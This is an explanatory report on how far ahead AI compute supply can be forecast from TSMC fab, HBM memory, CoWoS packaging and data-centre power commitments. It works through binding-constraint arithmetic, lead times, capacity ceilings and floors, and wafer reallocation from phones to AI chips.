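# How far ahead AI compute supply can be predicted from fab, packaging and power commitments

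## How AI chips are made, packaged and powered

AI compute supply is the computing power of AI chips that are made, powered and ready to use. Chip factories and grid connections take years to build, so companies have already begun work on part of the supply that AI developers will use later. How much of the future supply this work settles, and how far ahead a specialist in chips and power can see it, depends on how chips are made. This is because one firm dominates some steps, several firms share others, and AI's share of a supplier's output ranges from very little to almost all.

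### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The main examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips (called GPUs after the graphics processors they descend from), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. These companies design the chips, and other companies make them. Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Engineers tailor the design to one manufacturing process and send the files to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. For Google's TPU, the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

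A wafer is a thin, polished disc of silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. In the fab, machines coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light onto it through a photomask (a kind of stencil for the circuit) and etch away material along the resulting pattern. They repeat this, with other treatments in between, over hundreds of steps. Leading-edge chips also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A packaging plant then cuts the finished wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. The logic die does the computing.

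Yield, the share of dies that pass their tests, affects chip supply considerably. It is typically 50–85% for advanced processes and lower for bigger dies. Suppose a wafer holds 60 dies, 70% of them work, each finished chip uses two (as a Blackwell chip does) and 5% of chips fail during packaging. That wafer gives about 20 chips. Raising the die yield to 80% would increase this to about 23 without a new factory.

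Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell use its 5-nanometre family of processes, while Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 use N3, its 3-nanometre family. Analysts often estimate that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fab capacity. That figure may include an older generation of processes, so Epoch AI uses a range of 85–95%.

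A logic die is of little use unless data reaches it fast enough, so high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits right beside it. Memory makers build HBM by stacking memory dies and connecting them with vertical wires through the silicon. Only three companies supply it in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The largest holds about 57% of the market, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of market concentration along the AI supply chain. Memory per chip has risen from 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H100 to 141 on the H200 and 288 on the B300. By 2025 HBM made up about 60% of the cost of AI chip components.

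Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory into one chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer full of fine wiring. Older methods cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC has about 90% of this market too, according to Akimitsu. When a package fails, its logic dies and memory are usually scrapped with it, so poor packaging yield also reduces the supply of those parts.

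The finished chips go onto circuit boards and then into servers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips mostly reach customers in racks of 72, along with ordinary processors and networking gear. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro appear to assemble or sell most Nvidia servers, so this step depends much less on a single firm than the earlier ones do.

The last step is installation at a site with power. Besides servers, a data centre needs a building, network switches, cooling and power equipment. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and the whole site typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips. By that rule, 100,000 chips need roughly 200 megawatts. Without a grid connection or another power source of that size, they stay in storage. Installation can be fairly quick if the site is ready. In May 2025 CoreWeave,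 a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said it took about three months to get from delivery to first revenue, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. Ownership of the installed chips is again concentrated in a small group. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025.

### The scarcest input sets output

A chip with no memory is not a slightly worse chip. It cannot go on sale at all, and extra logic dies do not make up for the missing HBM. Ignoring losses along the way, the number of chips that the industry can finish in a month is therefore the smallest of three quantities:

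$$\text{chips} = \min\left(\frac{\text{logic dies}}{\text{dies per chip}},\ \frac{\text{HBM stacks}}{\text{stacks per chip}},\ \text{packaging slots}\right)$$

In an invented example, a chip needs two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and one packaging slot, and suppliers can provide 400,000 dies, 800,000 stacks and 120,000 slots in a month. That is enough dies for 200,000 chips and enough slots for 120,000, but only enough memory for 100,000, so the industry makes 100,000. Doubling packaging to 240,000 slots would leave output at 100,000 until more memory arrived. With 1.2 million stacks, the industry could then make 150,000 chips, compared with 120,000 if packaging had not expanded.

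Memory in this example is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets total output at a given time. It can change without anyone building or closing a factory. If designers move to a chip with twelve stacks, the original 800,000 stacks cover only about 67,000 chips. (Each of those may well be more powerful, which is one reason not to measure supply in chips.)

Power also limits usable supply, one step later. If the sites with electricity have room for only 80,000 of the 100,000 new chips, the other 20,000 can't be used until more powered space is available. So a forecaster who knows only the packaging capacity can set an upper limit on supply, but actual supply may be far lower because of memory or power.

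### How much of each input AI takes

In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers in Epoch AI's data (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (those made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes). A more detailed version of the same work gives slightly lower figures of about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic. Apple probably bought more N3-family wafers than all four combined.

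Epoch reads this as a sign that packaging and memory held back AI chip production in 2025, while logic limited it less. It reasons that an AI company short of wafers can outbid a phone maker for them, but one short of HBM would mostly be bidding against other AI companies. This seems right for 2025, though N3 wafers also ran short in 2026.

The percentages do not all measure the same thing. For CoWoS, Epoch divides what the designers used by what TSMC's lines could have processed, so a share close to 100% suggests that the lines were full. For HBM, it divides by what memory makers sold. Almost all HBM goes to AI, so the share would be high even in a glut and does not by itself show that memory was short. Suppliers' statements are better evidence of a shortage. SK Hynix and Micron said they were sold out for the year, and in December 2025 a Micron executive described the gap between demand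 and supply as the worst in 25 years in the industry.

The quarterly figures suggest that the binding constraint moved from packaging to memory. The four designers used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity in the winter of 2024–25. TSMC then added lines, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from roughly two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because US export controls shut Chinese buyers out of the HBM market from the end of 2024 and partly because Blackwell needs a lot of memory. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end estimates, and a single quarter's percentage could easily be several points off.

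### From finished wafers to later sales

An AI chip's inputs are used months before it ships. In its estimate of the 2025 shares, Epoch AI assumes that fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and that packaging and HBM are used about 8 weeks before. Chips shipped in 2025 therefore drew on wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. The more detailed version of the estimate uses 10 weeks for logic, with a range of 8 to 14, measured from when the wafer is finished, because it derives wafer counts from TSMC's revenue, which TSMC books on completed wafers.

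These lags make supply somewhat predictable a few months ahead, because later decisions can't add to the wafers already finished. A wafer that TSMC finishes at the start of January becomes chips on sale around the middle of March. If installation takes three months, those chips are in use by the middle of June. Assuming the 10-week lag from finished wafer to sale, about 77% of the logic in the chips sold in a given quarter comes from wafers that TSMC shipped in the previous quarter.

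Outsiders see less than this because TSMC reports wafer revenue by process, not by type of chip. AI makes up about a tenth of the total, so a strong quarter for N3 might only reflect strong phone sales. Packaging volumes track AI chips much more closely, because almost all CoWoS goes into them, but they give only about two months' notice.

Finished inputs also limit later supply but don't guarantee it. In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the H20, a version of Hopper that Nvidia had made for China. Epoch AI estimates that this stranded 600,000 to 700,000 chips that had already used wafers, memory and packaging. Reuters reported about 700,000 unsold H200s in Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025. A forecaster who counted the wafers correctly would still have been wrong about when those chips reached a data centre.

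### Counting compute

AI chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to mean much. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the chips' processing performance. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, divides a chip's maximum 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A TPU v7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in number between the second and third quarters of 2026 but doubled in computing power, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

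The H100-equivalent is based on chip specifications, but real performance also depends on factors such as memory. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared the two for inference (running a trained model). The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Even a perfect forecast of the supply of H100-equivalents could therefore greatly underestimate how much work the chips can do.

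It also matters whether a figure describes the flow, meaning the compute added in a year, or the stock, meaning all the compute that exists. The two have grown at different rates, and both rates are cited as the growth of "AI compute". Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. These figures are consistent because the second covers 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and quarterly additions grew about six-fold a year.

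At the end of 2025, the stock of AI chips sold so far came to around 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the working stock at about 16 million if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. Nobody outside the companies knows that installation time well. In the same analysis, the stock tripled during 2025, which implies that about two-thirds of the world's AI compute was less than a year old. When one year's production makes up that much of the stock, an error in predicting it carries over almost in full to the total.

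Even the past figures are estimates. Nvidia does not regularly publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue and likely prices, and most of its uncertainty ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given figures that can be used to check these estimates. He said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, and Epoch's revenue model gave 2.54 million, about 15% lower. For Hopper, the model gave 4.3 million against Huang's 4 million. This is good agreement for an outside estimate, but Epoch has better information about Nvidia than about any other chip designer.

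## Lead times, commitments and the argument that supply is predictable

Finished wafers indicate AI compute supply a few months ahead, but forecasting it years ahead requires looking at the plants. If a new plant takes three years to build, next year's capacity must already be standing or under construction, and a specialist can count it. This is a good argument, but people often state it without keeping its terms distinct, which makes supply look more predictable than it is.

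### What the terms mean

Lead time is the time from a decision to add capacity to usable output from it, but both the start and end points are vague. Epoch AI estimates fab lead times from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay to somewhere between the first chips, when yields may be terrible, and full production. The period between first chips and full production is called the ramp. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, according to the industry site SemiWiki. The same kind of fab can therefore have a lead time of two years or five, depending on which end point is used.

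In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei spoke of five to seven years, including the time to develop a new manufacturing process and to build and ramp the capacity for it. Epoch AI estimates that a company putting new tools into an existing fab needs only about two years. A forecaster needs to know the shortest lead time, because unforeseen supply can arrive that soon. Typical lead times can therefore mislead. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal.

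The predictability horizon is the longest time ahead at which a supply forecast keeps its error within a stated factor. It is easy to confuse with lead time, which is how long construction takes, but a four-year lead time for fabs doesn't mean that supply can be forecast four years ahead. Any claim about the horizon should state the factor, since forecasting to within 10% is much harder than forecasting to within a factor of two. In a fast-growing market, small errors in timing also become large errors in quantity. The flow of AI compute is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a forecast that has everything arriving six months too early, but is otherwise right, is too high by a factor of about 1.6.

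A commitment is a step toward new capacity that is hard to reverse, such as a building under construction or a paid tool order, whereas an announcement is easy to reverse. On the July call TSMC announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, probably for four or more extra fabs. When an analyst asked about the schedule, Wei said it would depend on the market. Until TSMC starts building or ordering tools, a forecaster can infer very little from the announcement about supply in any particular year.

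Announcements can also come late. Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that TSMC plans to start production at another N3 fab in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028. TSMC apparently made the plan public in April 2026, roughly 20 to 26 months before production is due to start. That is around the short end of the two to three years that Wei gives for construction alone, so TSMC may have begun some of the work before the announcement.

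A production line's capacity is the amount it could process in a given time, while its output is the amount that leaves the line in working order. Counting plants gives an estimate of capacity, but output can be well below that if yields are poor, inputs are missing or there are too few orders.

Short-run flexibility is the extra AI chip output companies can get within the lead time by running lines harder, converting them or taking capacity from other products. To increase output of its 3-nanometre process, N3, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools, sharing capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. Converting tools raises total AI chip output by less than it raises N3 output, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips use the 5-nanometre family and a converted tool may only move capacity from one AI chip to another.

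The size of this reserve depends on how much of an input AI already uses. AI used about a tenth of leading-edge wafers in 2025, so diverting another tenth from phones and computers would double AI's wafer supply without a new fab. AI already uses most CoWoS capacity, so packaging has no comparable reserve.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. New capacity takes years to go from decision to usable output.
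2. In the meantime, companies cannot stretch existing capacity much or redirect much of it to AI.
3. Specialists can see the commitments that companies have made.
4. Companies finish the committed capacity on time and use it for AI.
5. Capacity converts into compute at a known rate.

Therefore, specialists can predict AI compute supply for about one lead time ahead.

Long lead times and inflexible plants limit the supply of AI compute, even if plants are finished late or used for something else. A forecaster can count on a minimum supply only if the plants are finished on time and used for AI.

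Specialists inside TSMC have much more information about future plans than those outside it. TSMC's customers now engage with it at least two to three years in advance, according to company remarks that SemiWiki reproduced, and Wei said on the July call that TSMC had a very good idea of their multi-year product and production plans. When an analyst on that call asked for a three-year spending figure, the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, had no number to share. He said only that TSMC would exceed its spending of the past three years by even more than he had previously indicated.

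Independent analysts can partly show when spending will produce compute. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a large part of Google's roughly $180 billion of planned spending that year was for deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029, and another was for data centres to open in 2027. A forecaster who knows this split can assign the money to the right years, instead of dividing the total by the price of a chip and expecting far too much compute in 2026.

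Estimating compute from capacity also requires knowing the yield, the design of future chips and whether there will be somewhere to install them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned of chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" (quoted by Tunguz in *What If We Run Out of Capacity*).

### The economics of time to build

Economists have studied a very clean version of this situation. Kydland and Prescott (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, tried to explain business cycles with a model in which new capital takes several periods to build. Each stage of construction uses up resources, but Kydland and Prescott count only finished ships and factories as productive capital. If construction takes $J$ periods, a simple version of the rule for the capital stock $k$ is:

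$$k_{t+J} = (1-\delta)\,k_{t+J-1} + s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the capital that firms start building in period $t$, and $\delta$ is the share of the stock that wears out each period. A decision made now first affects the stock $J$ periods later. Until then, the stock depends only on past decisions, so anyone who knows what firms have started building can calculate it exactly.

Output is less certain than the capital stock because it can change while the stock is fixed. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) explains that when productivity suddenly rises, output rises immediately, before the capital stock can respond. This happens partly because the same capital produces more and partly because people work longer hours. Similarly, a chip plant can produce more with its existing equipment by improving yields or keeping its lines busier.

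The model also assumes that firms finish what they start on a fixed schedule. Construction times alone do not explain how much firms choose to build. *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985) fitted a very similar model to data, and the model left much of the variation in investment in buildings and equipment unexplained. Because construction takes time, the capital stock is predictable in the near future, but construction times help much less in predicting the decisions that determine the stock after that.

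### A ceiling and a floor

Real projects slip, so a forecaster has a range of possible supply instead of a single path. For one input, such as packaging, the highest possible capacity for AI at a time $h$ from now is:

$$C(h) = E + K(h) + X(h), \qquad h < L$$

$E$ is the existing capacity that serves AI, $K(h)$ is the committed capacity that could be ready by then at the earliest, $X(h)$ is the short-run flexibility, and $L$ is the shortest lead time for capacity that nobody has started. The corresponding floor is:

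$$F(h) = aE + K_{\min}(h)$$

Here $a$ is the share of existing capacity that would still make AI chips in a bad case, and $K_{\min}(h)$ is the committed capacity that would be in use for AI despite delays and cancellations.

The ceiling is the more reliable of the two. A plant that hasn't been started can't add to it within the lead time, however much AI companies are willing to pay. But a plant under construction can open a month late, two years late or never, and its builders may not know which. Pindyck, in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, calls this technical uncertainty, meaning that the time, effort and materials a project needs become clear only as the work proceeds.

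An upper bound on compute supply also takes less knowledge to set than a lower bound. The scarcest input limits output, so an upper bound on memory alone is enough to rule out forecasts that are too high, but ruling out forecasts that are too low requires a lower bound on every input.

The ceiling can still be wrong if the forecaster uses official opening dates. SemiWiki recorded TSMC saying it is bringing forward existing fab projects in Taiwan and Arizona where it can. $K(h)$ should therefore include everything companies could finish by the date in question if they hurried.

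### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that packaging is the binding constraint and a new line takes 24 months from decision to usable output. Existing lines can package 100,000 AI chips a month. Companies are already building line A, which should add 40,000 a month by month 12, and line B, which should add another 80,000 by month 24. Running the old lines harder could add 10,000 a month by month 12 and 20,000 by month 24, but no more after that.

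In the bad case, 5% of the existing capacity goes to other products, and each new line reaches only half its planned output by its due date. Both lines are complete by month 36. By then, lines that companies have not started yet could add anywhere from zero to 240,000 a month.

| Months ahead | Ceiling (chips a month) | Floor (chips a month) | Best single forecast | Largest error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
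| 12 | 150,000 | 115,000 | 131,000 | 1.14 |
| 24 | 240,000 | 175,000 | 205,000 | 1.17 |
| 36 | 480,000 | 215,000 | 321,000 | 1.49 |

The ceiling at month 24, for example, is 100,000 + 120,000 + 20,000. The floor is 95,000 from the old lines, 40,000 from line A and 40,000 from line B. The best single forecast minimizes the largest possible error, measured as a ratio. It is the geometric mean of the ceiling and the floor, $\sqrt{C \times F}$, and its largest error factor is $\sqrt{C/F}$. The horizon for a stated factor $f$ is the longest period over which $\sqrt{C/F}$ stays at or below $f$.

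If capacity changes in a straight line between the dates in the table, the horizon is about seven months for a factor of 1.1, about 26 months for 1.25 and three years for 1.5. The lead time is 24 months in every case.

The result is sensitive to the other premises. If line B could be a year late and add nothing by month 24, the horizon for a factor of 1.25 falls from 26 months to about 18. If line B instead keeps to its original range but flexibility is much greater, adding up to 50,000 chips a month by month 12 and 100,000 by month 24, the horizon falls to about ten months. That much flexibility would double the original capacity, which is implausible for packaging but quite possible for logic wafers, because AI uses only a small share of them. A long lead time for fabs therefore doesn't by itself make AI's wafer supply predictable.

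These figures are for chips, and converting them to compute adds error. If the forecaster knows the performance of the average chip in two years only to within a factor of 1.2, the largest error at month 24 rises from 1.17 to about 1.4. In practice the floors and ceilings are also estimates, so a horizon needs a success rate as well as a factor, such as being within a factor of 1.25 nine times out of ten.

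### Why companies wait, and why they finish

A commitment is informative because it is expensive to undo. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses an imaginary widget factory to explain why companies are slow to commit. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected net value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today. The owner should wait even though building now looks profitable, because the owner can't recover the $800 if the price falls.

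When an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, whether AI demand was real, he said he was "very nervous" about it because TSMC had to invest $52–56 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*. By July, TSMC had raised its 2026 budget to $60–64 billion. That increase is better evidence about future supply than any statement of confidence, although only the money already spent or under contract is committed.

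A company can also stop a large project between stages. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) models a firm that can spend only so much a year on construction and earns nothing until the project is complete. Each payment buys the option to make the next one. In the main example, a firm with $5 million left to spend should continue only if the finished project would currently be worth at least $9.49 million. It should pause if the value is $8 million, even though that is well above the remaining cost. As the remaining cost shrinks, it takes worse news to stop the work.

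This makes commitment a matter of degree. It depends more on how much the company still has to spend, and what it would lose by stopping, than on how much it has already spent. The model probably makes stopping look somewhat too attractive, since it assumes that a firm can pause and restart for free. But the basic point applies to AI. Epoch AI expects investors to scale up in steps and check the returns before each one, so work on the early steps is weak evidence that the later ones will follow.

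The same logic applies to keeping a plant open once it is complete. Pindyck cites copper mines from the 1970s that owners kept running in the mid-1980s, when real copper prices were at their lowest since the Great Depression. Closing and later reopening them would have been costly, and prices might recover. A packaging line is likely to stay open through a slump for similar reasons, though it is less certain to go on making AI chips.

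### Three hard cases

A finished fab shell with no tools in it cannot make wafers, even though its owner has spent a lot of money on the building. Epoch AI estimates that the most advanced tools take around 12 to 18 months to arrive, and that installation and ramp bring the total to about two years. If nobody has ordered tools, the shell adds nothing to the floor or the ceiling for most of that period. It does shorten the lead time of a later decision to add capacity, from the four to five years that Epoch AI gives for a completely new fab to about two. An industry with many empty shells can therefore respond faster to demand, and a forecaster's ceiling holds for less time.

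A paid position in a grid queue is harder to judge. It is a place in line for a large-load connection, the permission and equipment a data centre needs to draw power from the grid. Suppose a developer has paid for a position but has no tenant, meaning no AI company has agreed to use the site. If the fee is small compared with the cost of the data centre, the developer can abandon the site at little cost, so the floor should exclude it. The ceiling should include it if someone could finish it and install chips by the date in question. Adding up every such position would give a generous upper limit on powered sites but a very poor forecast.

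With a cancellable supply contract, the cancellation fee matters more than the headline value. Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $1 billion for chips, has paid nothing yet and can cancel for $100 million. If the chips turn out to be worth less than $900 million to the buyer, cancelling is cheaper than taking them, so the contract commits the buyer to only $100 million. The effect of a cancellation on total supply depends on what the supplier has already built, so a forecaster needs to know that as well as the contract terms. If the supplier has already built the line, another AI company may buy the chips, leaving total supply unchanged even though the first buyer's share has fallen. If the supplier was waiting for the contract before ordering tools, the cancellation may mean that the capacity is never built.

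### Commitments and smooth growth

A forecast of AI compute supply can also be accurate for a reason unrelated to commitments. If supply has been growing steadily, extrapolating the trend may give accurate forecasts for years without any knowledge of the supply chain. That accuracy would show that growth was smooth, but not that construction times had made it predictable. Knowledge of commitments improves forecasts only if forecasts based on it are more accurate than extrapolation.

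The difference between the two methods is clearest when their forecasts conflict. In the invented example, suppose that compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Two more years of this would bring it to 6.25 times today's level, but the ceiling on packaged chips is only 2.4 times today's. The trend can continue only if the average new chip becomes at least 2.6 times as powerful. A specialist can compare that figure with chip companies' planned designs and, if they fall short, predict a slowdown that past growth doesn't show. Epoch AI argues that lead times lengthen as investments grow, which would also slow the trend. Beyond the lead time, the ceiling no longer constrains the forecast, and the specialist too has to assume something about growth.

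The methods are also not fully independent. TSMC decides how much to build based partly on the plans of its customers and of the cloud companies they sell to, and recent growth presumably influences those plans. A trend forecast and a count of construction sites may therefore agree because both reflect the same expectations about demand. If those expectations are too high, companies may still finish much of the capacity, and the correction would appear first in projects they haven't started.

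## What a decision to build a fab settles about wafer supply

Fabs take years to build, so leading-edge wafers should be a good test of the argument that construction times make supply predictable. But AI shares these wafers with other products more than it shares any other input. TSMC's total wafer output is limited over the next two years, but it can change how many wafers become AI chips much sooner, so a forecast of AI's share can be badly wrong even when the forecast of total output is right.

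### From land to full output

The first step in building a fab is securing a site. This took TSMC about half a year for a new 2-nanometre fab in Tainan, even though the city had already planned industrial land in the area. TSMC's construction team approached the mayor about land in late 2025, and the company signed the land contract in June 2026, according to *台積電宣布臺南再蓋新廠 南市府：積極協助行政程序* (黃, 2026).

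Contractors then put up the building and fit out the cleanroom, where the tools will run in filtered air. The chipmaker can order tools during construction. The most advanced ones take 12 to 18 months to arrive, so waiting until the building is finished to order them could add more than a year. Once the tools arrive, engineers install them and qualify the line by running test wafers until the chips meet customers' requirements.

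TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows how long these later stages take. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in mid-January, Wei said that the building was complete and that TSMC would install the tools during 2026. The company now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, at least 17 to 20 months after the building was finished. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of two years for putting new tools into an existing fab.

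Output still has to ramp up after volume production begins. TSMC's newest process, N2, entered high-volume manufacturing in the last quarter of 2025, but its share of wafer revenue in the following quarter was too small to appear in the company's breakdown. It reached 3% in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to the October earnings call, which 张 (2026) transcribed in *台积电法说会*. A forecaster who took "high-volume manufacturing" to mean full supply would have predicted that supply most of a year too early.

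On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei repeated several times that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp, partly in answer to a question about Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build. Wei had an interest in telling investors that a new competitor would find no shortcuts, but he used the same figures for TSMC's own spending. In January he said that the money TSMC was starting to spend in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and a little in 2027, and that TSMC was aiming at 2028 and 2029.

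The five to seven years that Wei mentioned in July also include the time to develop a new process, in this case A14, the successor to N2. TSMC doesn't have to repeat that research when it adds N3 capacity, so the longer figure is little help in predicting how soon more N3 wafers could arrive. It is more useful for predicting what kinds of chips will exist. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028, so a forecaster can already rule out large numbers of A14 chips in data centres before then.

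Competing fabs can't fill the gap quickly either. Wei said in January that customers need two to three years to learn a complex new process and design a product for it, and then one to two years to ramp up production. This is again a claim about his competitors, and it applies less to customers who have already learned a competitor's process and designed for it. Samsung has won some Tesla chip programmes, for example. But TSMC has around 90% of advanced capacity, so other companies would have to grow enormously to change the world total within two years.

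### The planned N3 fabs

TSMC does not normally add capacity for a process once it has reached its target. It also tends to reserve land in Taiwan for its newest process, because production engineers there need to work closely with the research teams. But in April 2026 TSMC announced a plan for three more N3 fabs, mainly to meet demand for AI chips, and it added a fourth in October. A specialist relying on TSMC's past behaviour would have expected only the fabs that it had already assigned to N3.

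| Fab | State of the building | Volume production | Full output after a ramp of one to two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, in the April plan | Not stated | First half of 2027 | First half of 2028 to first half of 2029 |
| Arizona, second fab | Complete by January 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | Third quarter of 2028 to third quarter of 2029 |
| Japan, second fab | Under construction by January 2026 | 2028 | 2029 to 2030 |
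| Tainan, added in October | Unclear | First half of 2028 | First half of 2029 to first half of 2030 |

The last column may be somewhat pessimistic. TSMC's engineers have been making N3 chips since late 2022 and know how to get good yields, so a new N3 fab should ramp faster than the first fab for a new process. Even so, these four fabs will add very little in 2027. Nearly all N3 wafers in 2026, and most in 2027, have to come from existing fabs.

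An outsider can know that a fab is being built without knowing whether it will ever make wafers suitable for AI chips. The Japanese fab was already under construction in January when TSMC said that the fab's technology would depend on customers' needs and the market. By April, TSMC had chosen N3.

TSMC's plans for the next two years also changed during 2026. On the July call, an analyst said TSMC had recently shown a symposium its planned growth rates, with capacity for the 2-nanometre family growing about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, nearly tripling, and combined capacity for the 3- and 5-nanometre families growing 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. She asked whether TSMC still expected those rates, and Wei said the growth was now bigger but did not say by how much. TSMC therefore changed its forecast of its own 2027 capacity with at most a year and a half to go.

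### More wafers from the same fabs

In the meantime, TSMC is trying to get more output from its existing fabs. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected N3 lines to run at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. A line can exceed its rating because the rating is an estimate of what it can normally process, and engineers can increase that by cutting idle time or speeding up a slow step. TSMC is also moving some N3 production steps to other fabs, which frees the N3 lines to start more wafers.

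Converting 5-nanometre tools to N3 adds few AI chips while Blackwell is still made on those tools. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell its N3 successor, Rubin, in 2026. Conversion becomes more useful as Nvidia's customers switch to Rubin. Chiam and colleagues also think TSMC lacks the cleanroom space for many more N3 tools, however quickly it could buy them. TSMC plans to close two old fabs that use smaller wafers and give the space to leading-edge products.

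TSMC's accounts give a rough idea of how much all this adds. N3 brought in 28% of wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025, when total revenue was $33.7 billion, and 33% in the third quarter of 2026, when total revenue was $46.7 billion. If wafers made up about the same share of total revenue in both quarters, N3 revenue grew by roughly 60% in nine months, before any of the four new fabs had opened. Revenue from the 5-nanometre family also rose by about a tenth over the same period, so N3's growth did not simply replace 5-nanometre revenue.

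Higher prices explain some of this. An analyst on the January call estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had been rising by around 20% a year, including the effect of the shift to newer processes. Even if N3 prices rose by the full 20%, N3 output would still have grown by about a third. Some of that growth presumably came from tools TSMC had ordered earlier for its existing N3 fabs, and a well-informed specialist could have counted those as commitments. Short-run flexibility is therefore probably less than a third, but it's hard to believe it is close to zero.

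Even TSMC, which has the best view of its own fabs, could not or would not forecast its 2026 revenue to within 10% at the start of the year. In January it expected revenue to grow by close to 30%, and by October it expected about 44%. That would make the year's revenue about 11% higher than first forecast, even though Wei was already describing capacity as very tight in January. Higher prices, more packaging work and TSMC's habit of forecasting cautiously could account for much of the difference.

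### Taking wafers from phones

The easiest way to get more AI wafers is to make fewer phone chips. Both can run on the same N3 lines, so the switch needs no new building and few if any new tools. If $W$ is the total number of N3 wafers and $s$ is AI's share of them, the number of AI wafers is:

$$A = s \times W$$

Construction times limit total wafer output $W$ but have no direct effect on AI's share $s$. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. On those figures, the number of AI wafers would grow by about 43% even if TSMC's total N3 output did not grow. If total output grew by 20%, the number of AI wafers would grow by about 72%.

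These shares are far higher than Epoch AI's estimate of about a tenth of advanced wafers for 2025. Epoch counted only AI chips and included the 5-nanometre family, while Chiam and colleagues counted only N3 and included the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. But most of the difference probably comes from a real change, because the main AI chip families are all moving to N3 in 2026, and phones and computers dominated demand for the process before then.

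Chiam and colleagues also estimated how many more AI chips could be made from wafers meant for phones. They expected phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Moving 5% of these to AI, or about 22,000 wafers, would make about 0.1 million more Rubin chips or 0.3 million more of Google's TPU v7. Moving 25%, or about 109,000 wafers, would make about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs.

Rounding explains why the Rubin figures show seven times as many chips from five times as many wafers. Making 0.7 million Rubins from 109,000 wafers works out to about 6.4 per wafer, so 22,000 wafers would make 0.14 million, which rounds to 0.1 million. Both TPU figures come to nearly 14 chips per wafer.

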